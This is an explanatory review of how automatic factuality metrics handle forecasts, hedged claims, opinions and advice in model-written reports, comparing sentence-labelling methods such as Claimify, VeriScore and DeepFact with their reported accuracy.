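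When a verifier checks a forecast that a city will replace its whole fleet by 2032, the search may return a press release in which the city says it will do so. The wording matches, so a verifier that follows VeriScore's definitions could return "supported", although the press release is evidence only of the plan. Huang and colleagues set a stricter standard for DeepFact. The evidence must be sufficient to guarantee the claim as stated, and a press release cannot guarantee what happens in 2032.

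Under the looser standard, a forecast passes if other people have made it, regardless of its quality. Suppose two reports each contain 40 factual claims, 30 of them supported, and ten forecasts. One report's forecasts come from the press, and all ten pass. The other's are original, and all ten fail. Their factual precisions are 0.80 and 0.60, although both should score 0.75.

Some indirect evidence suggests that verifiers err in this direction. Rajendhran and colleagues reviewed 401 of VeriFastScore's verdicts and judged about 34 to be wrong. About 26 of those were false verdicts of "supported", many of which came from partial matches, including evidence about similar subjects at different times. A forecast and a press release about the corresponding plan also match only partially, but the researchers did not report results for forecasts separately.

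*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that make forecasts. A single invented news article reversed four models' forecasts on prediction-market questions in 74 per cent of cases (51 per cent for sports and 88 per cent for politics). These models were forecasting, not checking claims, so the results don't give a pass rate for any verifier. But a verifier with only search results has the same difficulty telling a well-founded forecast from an invented one.

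### Hedged claims

"X may cause Y" is a weaker claim than "X causes Y", so it needs less evidence. One suggestive study or a plausible mechanism is enough to support it, and a checker could contradict it only with evidence that X cannot cause Y, which rarely exists. A verifier that interprets the hedge correctly will therefore mark as supported almost any hedged claim that someone has investigated.

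The word "may" also has two meanings that call for different treatment. "Aspirin may cause stomach bleeding" normally means that it does so in some people, which is well documented, so the extractor can fairly remove the hedge if it adds "in some people". "Electric buses may reduce childhood asthma" more likely means that nobody is sure, and removing the hedge would produce a claim that the writer avoided making.

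Two extraction prompts from 2025 treat hedges differently. VeriFastScore's prompt excludes hypotheticals and gives "would be" and the subjunctive mood as examples. "May reduce" is neither of these, so the model has to decide whether it counts as a hypothetical. (A related prompt, which Rajendhran and colleagues used to choose training questions, actually states that opinions and hypotheticals are "considered factually verifiable". A "not" seems to be missing. It apparently did little harm, since more than 90 per cent of 200 chosen questions that they inspected led to answers full of facts.)

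For hedges such as "may be" and "could be", the prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tells the model to extract the underlying association, typical use or commonly reported function. The association must be traceable to documentation, community consensus or reputable user reports. The prompt excludes speculation that nobody has reported. It also tells the model to extract claims exactly as stated, which is hard to reconcile with removing a hedge.

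Two of the three verifiable claims in the bus passage were supported. Suppose the passage also contained "Electric buses may reduce childhood asthma". One study has found less asthma along routes with electric buses but could not show that the buses caused this.

| Treatment of the new sentence | Extracted claim | Verdict | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFastScore, if "may" counts as hypothetical | None | None | 2/3 = 0.67 |
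| VeriFastScore, if it does not | "Electric buses may reduce childhood asthma." | Supported | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Chen and colleagues, cautious wording | "Electric buses are associated with less childhood asthma." | Supported | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Chen and colleagues, strong wording | "Electric buses reduce childhood asthma." | Inconclusive | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The last two rows use the same prompt, which doesn't settle how strong the extracted association should be.

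The effect is larger in text with many hedges, such as medical advice. An answer might have 40 plain claims, 32 of them supported, and 20 hedged claims. Leaving out the hedged claims gives a precision of 0.80. If the extractor keeps the hedges and all 20 claims are supported, precision rises to 0.87. If it removes the hedges, which makes the claims stronger, and only eight are supported, precision falls to 0.67. A 20-point difference between two models could therefore come entirely from the extraction prompt.

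Chen and colleagues' requirement that an association be documented probably raises measured precision as a side effect. The extraction prompt contains no search results, so the model must judge from memory whether documentation exists. It will presumably recognise well-known associations more often than false or obscure ones, so the false ones will drop out before verification.

A checker that looks only for contradictions is even more lenient, because few sources will contradict a claim that something "may" be true. Chen and colleagues' own training reward uses this kind of checker, so training could increase a model's reward by making it hedge more.

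Another option is to treat the hedge as a statement of confidence and test whether that confidence is justified. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as a judge to convert hedging words into probabilities. To test the judge, the researchers gave it sentences in which a named person believes, with varying certainty, one of 20 statements about daily life. Outsiders could not tell whether the statements were true, so the judge had to rely on the hedge rather than its own knowledge. If such a judge converts "likely" to 70 per cent, about 70 of every 100 claims that a model describes as likely should turn out to be true. This approach also penalises excessive hedging, because a model that describes well-established facts as merely "possible" is badly calibrated.

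### Definitions from law and finance

American securities law defines statements about the future because investors may sue when a company's forecasts are wrong. The U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, which Congress added in 1995, lists several kinds of "forward-looking statement", including projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans and objectives for future operations, statements of future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these.

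The list is meant to limit liability, so it includes material that a fact-checker could check. An assumption may concern the present, such as the number of vehicles a company owns. A statement about management's plans is also partly about the present, because it claims that those plans exist.

The law protects a company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company labels the statement as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could change the result. It also protects the company if the investor can't prove that the responsible person knew the statement was false or misleading. Exceptions include statements made in an initial public offering. The law imposes no duty to update a forecast.

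The test of knowledge is a useful model for factuality evaluation because it depends on what the speaker knew, not on the outcome. For a deep research agent, a rough equivalent is whether the forecast conflicts with the agent's own search results. If the agent had retrieved an article reporting that the council postponed the deadline to 2038, sentence 7 would be misleading when the agent wrote it, and a checker could establish that without waiting until 2032.

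Finance researchers have also built classifiers for forward-looking statements. *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?* (2023) uses a prompt that describes these as beliefs and opinions about a firm's future events or results, and has a model classify sentences as specific, non-specific or not forward-looking. Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, used the same three classes on 1,000 sentences from companies' annual reports. They count a statement as specific if it gives an expectation, plan or target for an identified company, and they count warnings that could apply to almost any company as non-specific.

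A statement can be specific to a company without being measurable. "We plan to expand in Asia" has no date or target, so nobody could say when the plan had failed. A factuality metric that kept all specific statements for later checking would still need to identify the ones with a clear outcome.

Liu and colleagues compared FinBERT, a small language model that two of them had earlier helped to train for this task, with two commercial systems, Jev and GPT-6 Luna, which had no such training. The commercial systems return a probability for each class. The table shows the share of each class that each system labelled correctly:

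| True class | FinBERT | Jev | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not forward-looking | 97% | 86% | 88% |
| Non-specific | 91% | 65% | 53% |
| Specific | 81% | 86% | 89% |
| All sentences | 92% | 80% | 78% |

The commercial systems were better at recognising specific statements and much worse with vague ones. The first row may matter most for a factuality metric, because a metric that removed everything labelled forward-looking would lose 3 per cent of ordinary sentences with FinBERT and 12 to 14 per cent with the other two. The effect of mistakes on vague statements is harder to judge, because those mislabelled as specific would still be removed, while those mislabelled as ordinary would reach the verifier.

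FinBERT had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples how the annotators classified sentences. Its lead might also shrink on model-written reports, which contain less of the standard legal wording found in annual reports.

### Scoring forecasts later

If the score leaves out every forecast, a model isn't penalized for making bad ones. In a report on a market or a policy, the forecasts may be what the reader cares about most. A dated, measurable forecast will eventually have a definite answer, so an evaluator could store it with its deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome, then score it after the deadline.

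Forecasters commonly use the Brier score for this, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies it to language models and prediction markets. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score over $n$ forecasts is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Suppose an evaluator reads "will" as a probability of 0.95 and "will probably" as 0.7. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.90 with the first wording and 0.49 with the second. Hedging worsens the Brier score if the event does happen, whereas it tends to raise factual precision in both cases.

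The main objection is that this measures forecasting skill rather than factuality. A careful report may give the best available estimate and still be wrong, while a careless one may be right by luck. A model could also be good at verifying events but poor at predicting them. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the difference between these tasks with two prompts. One states that the event has already occurred or is under way and instructs the model to search for it and verify the details. The other gives an earlier date and includes the warning, "There is no correct answer to be found online."

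The Brier score also depends on the subject. If an event has a true probability $q$ and the writer states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero when the writer states the true probability. The second remains however good the writer is, at 0.25 for an event as uncertain as a coin toss and about 0.05 for one with a probability of 95 per cent. A perfect forecaster would therefore score worse on predicting close elections than on predicting whether a scheduled bus will run. Models' forecasting skill also varies by subject, according to *Future Is Unevenly Distributed: Forecasting Ability of LLMs Depends on What We're Asking* (2025).

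The objection is a good reason to keep the two scores separate, but not to discard the forecasts. An evaluator could count the report of an announced plan toward factual precision now and the prediction toward a separate forecasting score, comparing models only on the same questions.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines would inflate the results, because a forecast that something will happen by a certain date can come true early but usually can't fail until that date. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts of events by 2032, of which 60 will come true. By 2029, 30 have come true and five have become impossible. Counting only those 35 would give a success rate of 86 per cent, instead of the final 60 per cent.

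## Opinions, evaluations and advice

Readers will eventually be able to check whether the city replaces its bus fleet by 2032, but not whether a 12 per cent fall in maintenance costs is "impressive", because the sentence does not say how large a fall must be to count as impressive. "Councils should buy electric buses" is also uncheckable, because it depends on values as well as facts. Two readers could agree on every fact about the buses and still disagree about whether cleaner air is worth the money.

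### Unstated standards

A writer can often supply a missing standard in a few words, and Niwa and colleagues use this as a test in JSFactCheckBench. A claim about "a large budget" becomes checkable once it states a figure, a definition or a basis of comparison. These additions don't all do the same work:

| Wording | What a checker can settle |
|---|---|
| "The city spends a large sum on buses." | Nothing definite |
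| "The city spends a large sum, 30 million euros, on buses." | The amount, but not whether it is large |
| "The city spends more on buses than any other city in the country." | The comparison |
| "The city spends a large sum on buses, over 5 per cent of its budget." | Whether the sum is large in that sense |

If a verifier marks the whole claim about 30 million euros as supported, "large" has passed without a check.

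In their study of political speeches, Ni and colleagues gave annotators a similar scale. "Birmingham is small" is not verifiable, "Birmingham is small compared to London" is a "maybe" because it could refer to area or population, and "Birmingham is small compared to London in population" is verifiable. The annotator then decides whether each "maybe" leans towards fact or opinion.

The "maybe" seems too cautious here, since London is larger on both measures. Vague words can also have clear cases. Factcheck-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of claims from model-written answers, includes the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. The claim gives no standard for "large", so it would presumably be unevaluable under Niwa and colleagues' test. Yet when Huang and colleagues reviewed it for DeepFact, they labelled it true because an abacus uses no power beyond a little human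 effort.

Their decision makes sense if we consider the range of thresholds that reasonable readers might use. Let $x$ be the measured amount, and suppose that reasonable thresholds for "large" run from $a$ to $b$. The claim that the amount is large is true for all these readers if $x > b$, false for all of them if $x < a$, and dependent on the reader only if $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$. If the thresholds for a large saving run from 5 to 20 per cent, reasonable readers could disagree about whether a saving of 12 per cent is large, but they would all call a saving of 40 per cent large.

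Discarding every relative term would lose these clear cases, but a labeller could do it from the wording alone. The range test requires knowing $x$, which may take a search.

### Superlatives and claims of consensus

A superlative is checkable if it comes with a measure. In Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues, 2018), the statement that American health care costs per person are the highest in the developed world counts as factual, while "Democracy is the greatest form of government" counts as an opinion.

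Many superlatives in research reports fall between these two, because evidence bears on them but there is no agreed measure. For example, a sentence in DeepFact calls reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects. The expert marked it as inconclusive, not as non-verifiable. Recent reviews noted that reinforcement learning adapts well and runs quickly once trained, but they still widely recognised older search methods and hybrids as the state of the art. There were few direct comparisons.

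The right label depends on how we read "most promising":

- As the writer's own bet on the future, it is uncheckable. The sentence also states that reinforcement learning can learn adaptable scheduling policies that run in near real time. Under DeepFact's rules that factual part would decide the verdict, which would probably be "supported".
- As a claim about performance, it is inconclusive, because too few studies compare the methods directly.
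- As a claim about what researchers in the field think, it is checkable against reviews or a survey of experts. The expert found no consensus for it, but a preference for other methods today doesn't show that researchers consider them more promising.

"Inconclusive" seems the best choice. The sentence sums up a comparison of methods in a research report, so readers will take it as a summary of the evidence, and comparative studies could have supported it. Calling it non-verifiable would let the report overclaim without penalty. By contrast, it is hard to imagine a study that could confirm DeepFact's example of a subjective judgement, "Our approach is considerably more elegant than prior work."

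*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, classes a claim as subjective if it is an opinion, a recommendation or a forward-looking judgement about novelty, significance or impact that cannot be resolved from the paper under review alone. This is reasonable when the paper is the only evidence, but a verifier that searches the literature should keep claims of novelty, because an earlier paper with the same result would refute them.

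### Reported opinions

"Electric buses are ugly" is an opinion, but "The mayor finds electric buses ugly" is a statement about the mayor that an interview could confirm. Annotation guidelines generally make this distinction. In the CheckThat! shared tasks, research teams build systems for problems related to fact-checking. The CheckThat! guidelines, quoted in *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), class personal opinions and exhortations as subjective but other people's reported opinions as objective. Ni and colleagues likewise tell their labelling model that citing someone else's words is verifiable.

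A report of an opinion can also be checked against the record and found false, even when the opinion itself is a matter of values. Factcheck-Bench contains a claim that people saw the decision in *NYSRPA v. Bruen* as a setback for gun rights supporters. The case struck down a New York restriction on permits to carry guns, and commentators widely described it as a win for those supporters. Factcheck-Bench labelled the claim at least partly true, but DeepFact's verifier and the reviewers who checked the disagreement judged it false.

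The wording of an attributed opinion strongly affects whether it passes verification. "Some experts prefer electric buses" is true if two experts do, so a verifier will nearly always pass it, whereas checking "Most experts prefer electric buses" requires a survey. A writer who wants to express an opinion and still score well can therefore attribute it to "some experts".

The opposite problem arises when a writer puts "I believe" in front of a factual claim. Ni and colleagues give the example "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID." They object to excluding such sentences because a false claim can do harm with or without "I believe." The case for checking is even stronger in model-written text, since readers care whether the drug works and hardly care what the model believes. An extractor should drop "I believe" and keep the medical claim. But if the sentence reports a named politician's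 belief, both the attribution and the medical claim need checking.

### Advice

One answer in ExpertQA, the collection of model-written answers that specialists rated, includes the sentence "You should verify that your website is safe and trustworthy for your users." The specialist had rated it "definitely incorrect", but DeepFact's verifier marked it as supported because security organisations recommend such checks. The later review counted the sentence as true, with the comment that "supported" fits if ExpertQA treats recommendations as verifiable.

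A sentence advising a user to run security checks on a website can be read as at least three claims. The first is that security organisations recommend the checks, which published guidelines can confirm. The second is that the checks reduce the risk of an attack, which studies of websites could test. The third is that the user ought to carry them out, which depends on the user's goals and on what else the user could do with the time and money. A verifier that finds a guideline has confirmed only the first claim.

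Standard advice can be wrong for a particular reader. For example, if a manufacturer's manual recommends charging electric buses overnight, a verifier could mark "You should charge the buses overnight" as supported, even if the city that asked gets its cheapest electricity at noon.

Small changes in phrasing can also decide whether a labeller keeps a piece of advice. The prompt in *ElementCheck* tells the model to discard any sentence that consists entirely of subjective statements or imperatives. "Verify that your website is safe" is an imperative, but "You should verify that your website is safe" is grammatically a statement, so the model has to decide whether it is subjective. "It is recommended that you verify your website" is even more ambiguous because it leaves out who recommends this. Niwa and colleagues class statements about what is "recommended" as value statements, which would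 be a mistake for a sentence that names the organisation and the guideline.

A workable rule is to check advice as a fact only when the sentence contains an explicit claim that someone recommends the practice or that it has a certain effect. An answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.80. Counting ten pieces of standard advice as additional claims could change that to anywhere from 0.53, if none are judged supported, to 0.87, if all are.

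### DeepFact's audit of older benchmarks

Huang and colleagues found these cases when they ran their verifier on three older benchmarks and reviewed the items where its verdict differed from the existing label. One of the benchmarks, SciFact, pairs scientific claims with abstracts that support or refute them.

| Benchmark | Items tested | Disagreements | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 (15%) | On 12, the benchmark's own evidence did not justify its label. On the other 17, experts sided with the verifier 4 times and the benchmark 6 times, and could not decide 7 times. |
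| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 (45%) | 14 sentences were non-verifiable. In a random sample of 30 of the other 76, experts sided with the verifier 28 times and the benchmark twice. |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 (18%) | 32 disagreements probably reflected noise in the labels. |

The verifier and the benchmark agreed on 110 of 200 sentences from ExpertQA, or 55 per cent. Excluding the 14 non-verifiable sentences would raise agreement only to 110 of 186, or 59 per cent. Most of the disagreement was over ordinary factual sentences, such as one that wrongly defined an in-memory database as storing nothing on disk.

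The noise in Factcheck-Bench included subjective and ambiguous claims as well as labels that the evidence contradicted. The claim "China's Olympic success has been remarkable since 1980s" was labelled "false", but the verifier marked it as true, citing high medal counts since 1984. Huang and colleagues decided that it was non-verifiable because "remarkable" is subjective, although the facts strongly favoured the claim. This is hard to reconcile with their verdict on the abacus, since "large" has no stated standard either. Perhaps "remarkable" expresses admiration as well as an amount, but a labeller would discard both claims under a strict standard and accept both under a lenient one.

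Huang and colleagues estimate that the verifier's accuracy on Factcheck-Bench rises from 82 to 93 per cent after the review. Its accuracy would be 98 per cent if it were credited with all 32 noisy cases. The 93 per cent estimate implies credit for only 22 of them, perhaps because the other ten had no right answer.

The audit also shows that the verifier can pass a non-verifiable sentence, since it passed the suggestion to narrow the question. Huang and colleagues relabelled that suggestion as non-verifiable, but they accepted the verifier's pass for the advice about website security, which it had given for much the same reason. They don't report how many of the 14 sentences passed, so the audit gives no estimate of the pass rate for non-verifiable sentences.

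The samples are small, so although the reviews favoured the verifier in 28 of 30 cases, the true share could plausibly be from 79 to 98 per cent. The researchers who built the verifier picked out the 14 non-verifiable sentences and reviewed the Factcheck-Bench disagreements themselves. Outside experts reviewed the 30 ExpertQA sentences without seeing either verdict, but they could use language models, which may make the same mistakes as the verifier. Neither ExpertQA nor Factcheck-Bench records the reasons for its labels, so many disputes had no clear resolution.

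Reviewing only disagreements also misses some errors. If a specialist rated a piece of generic advice "definitely correct" and the verifier passed it, nobody reviewed it. The 14 sentences, or 7 per cent of the sample, are therefore a minimum. The sample also left out every sentence that a specialist rated "probably correct", "unsure" or "likely incorrect", and uncheckable sentences may well be more common among those.

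### Opinion as a way of phrasing

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five language models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict" without searching. All five were less accurate on claims presented as fact than on claims presented as opinion:

| Model | Presented as fact | Presented as opinion |
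|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% |

These results can't show that models handle real opinions well, though the title may suggest it, because Saju and colleagues first used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to filter out unverifiable claims. An "opinion" here is a claim that passed as verifiable but sounds like an opinion. GPT-3.5 also assigned the labels "fact" and "opinion", and the researchers agreed with 48 of the 50 they checked. The models are old by 2026 standards, and GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43 per cent of the claims. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models relied on tone and plausibility, which might help more with opinionated claims than with specific ones.

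In the study, GPT-3.5 labelled 60 per cent of the claims as presented as opinion. If those labels are roughly right, a labeller that discarded everything that sounded like an opinion would lose most of the claims that professional fact-checkers had managed to check.

A subjectivity classifier is a poor substitute for a verifiability labeller, even if it reproduces its own training labels perfectly, because subjective sentences can contain verifiable claims and objective ones may not. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) quotes two examples from English news articles. "Gone are the days when they led the world in recession-busting" is labelled subjective, though it implies that some country once recovered from recessions faster than others, which economic data could test. "The trend is expected to reverse as soon as next month" is labelled objective, although DeepFact would probably class it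 as a forward-looking statement and therefore non-verifiable.

### How far people agree

Mitchell and colleagues surveyed 5,035 American adults in early 2018. Each person classified five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements as factual or opinion. The researchers told them to ignore whether a factual statement was accurate and whether they agreed with an opinion. Most people classified at least three of the five statements in each set correctly, but someone guessing would have a 50 per cent chance of doing so in either set. Scripps News reported that 26 per cent classified all five factual statements correctly, compared with the roughly 3 per cent expected from guessing.

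Political loyalty affected the answers. Among Democrats, 89 per cent classed as factual the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States, compared with only 63 per cent of Republicans. More Democrats (37 per cent) than Republicans (17 per cent) wrongly classed as factual the opinion that a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour was essential for the economy.

People also tended to use "opinion" to mean "something I disagree with". They usually disagreed with the factual statements they misclassified as opinions, and they nearly always thought the statements they called factual were accurate. A labeller with this habit would discard claims it judged false. If its judgments were mostly right, it would remove more false claims than true ones, and measured precision would rise. The survey covered ordinary Americans, but it gives a reason to test whether model labellers do the same.

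Trained annotators agree much more often. Two doctoral students in Ni and colleagues' study independently decided whether 816 sentences from political speeches contained a verifiable fact. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.69. In the final labels, 64 per cent of the sentences were verifiable. If both annotators used the labels at about that rate, $p_e$ was 0.54 and they agreed on about 86 per cent of sentences, or six in every seven.

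A set of 140 tweets about COVID-19 was not clearly harder to label, although kappa was lower, at 0.58. Chance agreement was higher because 81 per cent of the tweets were verifiable, and the same calculation gives actual agreement of about 87 per cent.

Most of the annotators' disagreements about the speeches were over whether a sentence was specific enough to check. They eventually accepted a governor's remark that recent years had been "especially trying for our medical professionals" as checkable, because data on workload and stress could test it. They rejected another speaker's description of a policy as an "outrageous breach of our federal law" because it cited no provision and people could interpret the law differently. Both decisions are open to argument. For example, lawyers could probably assess the second claim if they knew which policy the speaker meant.

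*XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) also acknowledges that human readers can find it hard to tell whether a sentence is subjective. However, removing opinions would leave most disagreement about labels in place. In *Peerify*, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 800 claims from peer reviews, and a person decided the cases where they disagreed. The models disagreed on 41.4 per cent of the factual claims and 38.2 per cent of the subjective ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

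### Slanted text

If a metric leaves out opinions, a one-sided text can get a perfect score. A report could praise electric buses in every paragraph, mention only the cities where they worked well, and still have a factual precision of 100 per cent. Insinuation is even harder to catch. For example, the sentences "The mayor's brother works for the bus manufacturer" and "The city chose that manufacturer without a public debate" may both be true, but together they suggest corruption without asserting it.

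The objection is right about the gap, but counting opinions as unsupported would not close it. If two reports each contained 20 supported facts and five judgements, both would score 80 per cent, even if one report's judgements were balanced and the other's were loaded. The two sentences about the mayor, which contain no explicit opinion, would still score 100 per cent. The change would penalise open evaluation, which readers often want, and miss subtler slant.

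A better response is to measure slant separately. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) defends metrics such as VeriScore, arguing that they pick out checkable statements without implying that a report consists only of facts. Other measures can then assess the report's coverage, sourcing and reasoning.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that already does part of this for news articles. It highlights subjective sentences, shows their share of the text on a gauge from "objective" to "highly subjective", and also flags persuasion techniques. Its subjectivity classifier has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.87 in Turkish, 0.78 in English and 0.74 in German. It is accurate enough to point readers to subjective passages, but makes too many errors to rank two reports with similar amounts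 of opinion.

A subjectivity gauge would also miss the insinuation about the mayor, because both sentences are neutral in tone. An evaluator could write out the implied claim, "The city chose the manufacturer because of the mayor's brother", and check it, although readers may disagree about what a text implies. Detecting one-sided selection requires comparing the report with evidence it left out. DeepFact's list of common errors includes omitted counter-evidence and cherry-picked findings, but checking a single sentence will reveal them only if that sentence claims more than the full evidence supports.

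## Methods for labelling sentences, and their accuracy

A factuality metric has to make these judgements automatically, for every sentence of every answer it scores. Developers have placed the labeller at five different points in the pipeline, and its position determines what it can see:

| Position of the labeller | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before extraction | A sentence, its neighbours and the user's question | The sentence, a trimmed version of it, or nothing |
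| Inside the extraction prompt | A sentence with some context, or the whole answer | A list of claims, or a note that there are none |
| After extraction | One claim, the question and the answer | "Keep" or "discard" |
| Inside the verification prompt | A sentence or claim and the evidence | A verdict, with one option for uncheckable text |
| After a preliminary search | A sentence and some search results | "Verifiable" or "non-verifiable" |

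Filtering sentences before the search avoids looking for evidence on headings and advice, but later steps can't recover any fact the filter discards. A labeller that uses search results has more information, but it can wrongly label a claim uncheckable because the search found no source.

### Claimify's three stages

Claimify, the extraction system by Metropolitansky and Larson, begins with a selection stage. A language model is given the question, one sentence and up to five sentences on either side. It returns the sentence unchanged, a version with only the verifiable part, or a note that nothing in it is verifiable. Claimify runs this step three times and keeps the sentence if at least two of the answers find something verifiable. Three answers from the same model to the same prompt probably share most of their mistakes, so the vote reduces errors less than it would if the answers were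 independent. If each answer had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the vote would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time.

The disambiguation stage then checks for words with an unclear referent, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" leaves unclear whether both companies worked on both things. Claimify keeps such a sentence only if readers who saw the question and the preceding text would probably agree on one reading. In this example, they would agree if the preceding text said that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use. If readers probably wouldn't agree, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

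This stage also affects how the system treats opinions. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a man who emphasized the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". That phrase can be checked if it reports what the man said, but not if it is the writer's own interpretation.

In the decomposition stage, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims that make sense on their own. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a single sentence about two people who discuss the benefits of mentorship and networking becomes twelve claims. If the selection stage wrongly let through a similar sentence, that one mistake could add twelve uncheckable claims to the score.

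### Splitting mixed sentences

Claimify's selection stage trims the non-verifiable parts of mixed sentences. One Copilot answer described a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, and Claimify removed "mind blowing" and kept the number. Another sentence described organisms threatened by logging and mining and warned that they might not survive without conservation. Claimify removed the warning.

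Other cuts remove information that a fact-checker could use. In the prompt's examples, "AI is frequently discussed" becomes "AI is discussed", and "a pivotal role" in a project becomes "a role". It is possible to measure, at least roughly, how often people discuss something, and project records might show whether someone's role was pivotal.

Removing a word like "frequently" makes a claim easier to support, because "AI is frequently discussed" implies "AI is discussed" but not the reverse. A model that exaggerates could therefore get a higher factuality score if its adjectives and adverbs are removed. Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether claims followed from the source text, and 99 per cent of Claimify's did, but this test can't detect excessive trimming because the weaker claim still follows from the text.

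Removing an attribution makes the extracted claim stronger than the one in the answer, so a writer who reported the sources correctly could lose credit for it. Claimify's decomposition prompt requires keeping the information that a named person said something. But one example in the *ElementCheck* prompt drops "According to some sources" from a sentence about what inspired Stephen Hawking, which leaves a plain statement about his motives.

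### Testing Claimify

To test the selection of sentences, Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators label the 6,490 sentences in their 396 Copilot answers. The annotators practised on 18 answers in two rounds, then divided up the rest so that two people labelled each answer independently. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.44 and then 0.54 in the two practice rounds, and reached 0.72 in the final round. Both annotators were confident about 82 per cent of the sentences in the final round, and alpha for those was 0.86.

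Removing malformed sentences and those that Claimify labelled ambiguous left 5,900 sentences from ordinary chatbot answers. Of these, 63 per cent contained a factual claim, and the other 37 per cent had nothing to check.

They ran Claimify and five other methods on these sentences, all with GPT-4o. AFaCTA, from Ni and colleagues' study of political speeches, combines the answers to several prompts. Factcheck-GPT sorts sentences into facts, opinions, non-claims and "other" without using any context. For the methods that extract claims, a sentence counted as kept if the method extracted at least one claim from it.

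A method can keep the right sentence and still extract the wrong part of it. For example, from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", one extractor might produce claims giving the numbers of stars and stripes, while another might produce "The American flag is iconic" and a vague claim about numerous stars and stripes. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore also measured coverage by element. A model broke each sentence into elements, or separate pieces of information, labelled each element as verifiable or not, and checked whether the extracted claims included that element. An extractor does well if it includes the verifiable elements and does not explicitly state the others.

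| Method | Verifiable sentences kept | Non-verifiable sentences left out | Sentence accuracy | Verifiable elements included | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| AFaCTA | 94.5% | 59.8% | 81.6% | – | – |
| Factcheck-GPT | 96.1% | 56.5% | 81.5% | – | – |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 65.0% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
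| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% | 63.7% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

SAFE and DnD discard very few sentences, and their accuracy is only slightly above the 63 per cent that labelling every sentence verifiable would give. VeriScore discards too many. Of the sentences it discarded, 36 per cent contained a factual claim, compared with about 10 per cent for Claimify. But fewer than 2 per cent of the sentences it kept were non-verifiable, compared with 7 per cent for Claimify and 36 per cent for SAFE.

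The comparison favours Claimify. The annotators' guidelines and Claimify's selection prompt share many examples, such as "Technological progress should be inclusive", while the other methods used their own definitions. One of the two researchers was also an annotator and decided the final label whenever two annotators disagreed after the practice rounds. With a different definition or a different person settling disagreements, Claimify's ten-point lead would probably shrink, although it seems too large to disappear.

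Leaving out the sentences that Claimify labelled ambiguous also helped Claimify, because any facts it lost in those sentences didn't count as misses. Judging by the totals, this removed only about 70 sentences beyond the malformed ones. If all of them contained facts, the share of verifiable sentences that Claimify kept would fall from 94 to about 92 per cent.

The figures for elements need more caution because they cover only the 81 per cent of sentences where the model's element labels agreed with the annotators on whether there was anything to check. The researchers reviewed 80 of these sentences and found the elements and their labels fully correct in 76. The 81 per cent is also a rough measure of GPT-4o's accuracy as a labeller, and it nearly matches the results for AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT. Claimify's longer prompt and its match with the annotators' definition seem to account for its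 accuracy above that level.

### ElementCheck and newer models

*ElementCheck*, from August 2026, also filters sentences before verification, but it processes the whole answer in one call. The model receives the question and a list of the answer's sentences. It returns an empty string for each sentence it classifies as unverifiable, trims partly verifiable sentences, and replaces pronouns with names. Including the whole answer helps with lists. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a report of what a company did, and that the line introducing the list may lie outside Claimify's window of five sentences.

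The examples in ElementCheck's prompt show how hard it is to apply the rule consistently. In one, the model should change "a very useful tool" to "a useful tool", which is still a judgement. In another, it should discard a line stating that scientists attribute Antarctica's ice loss to several interacting physical drivers, because the line introduces a list. That statement is checkable, and the list items don't repeat it if they only name the drivers.

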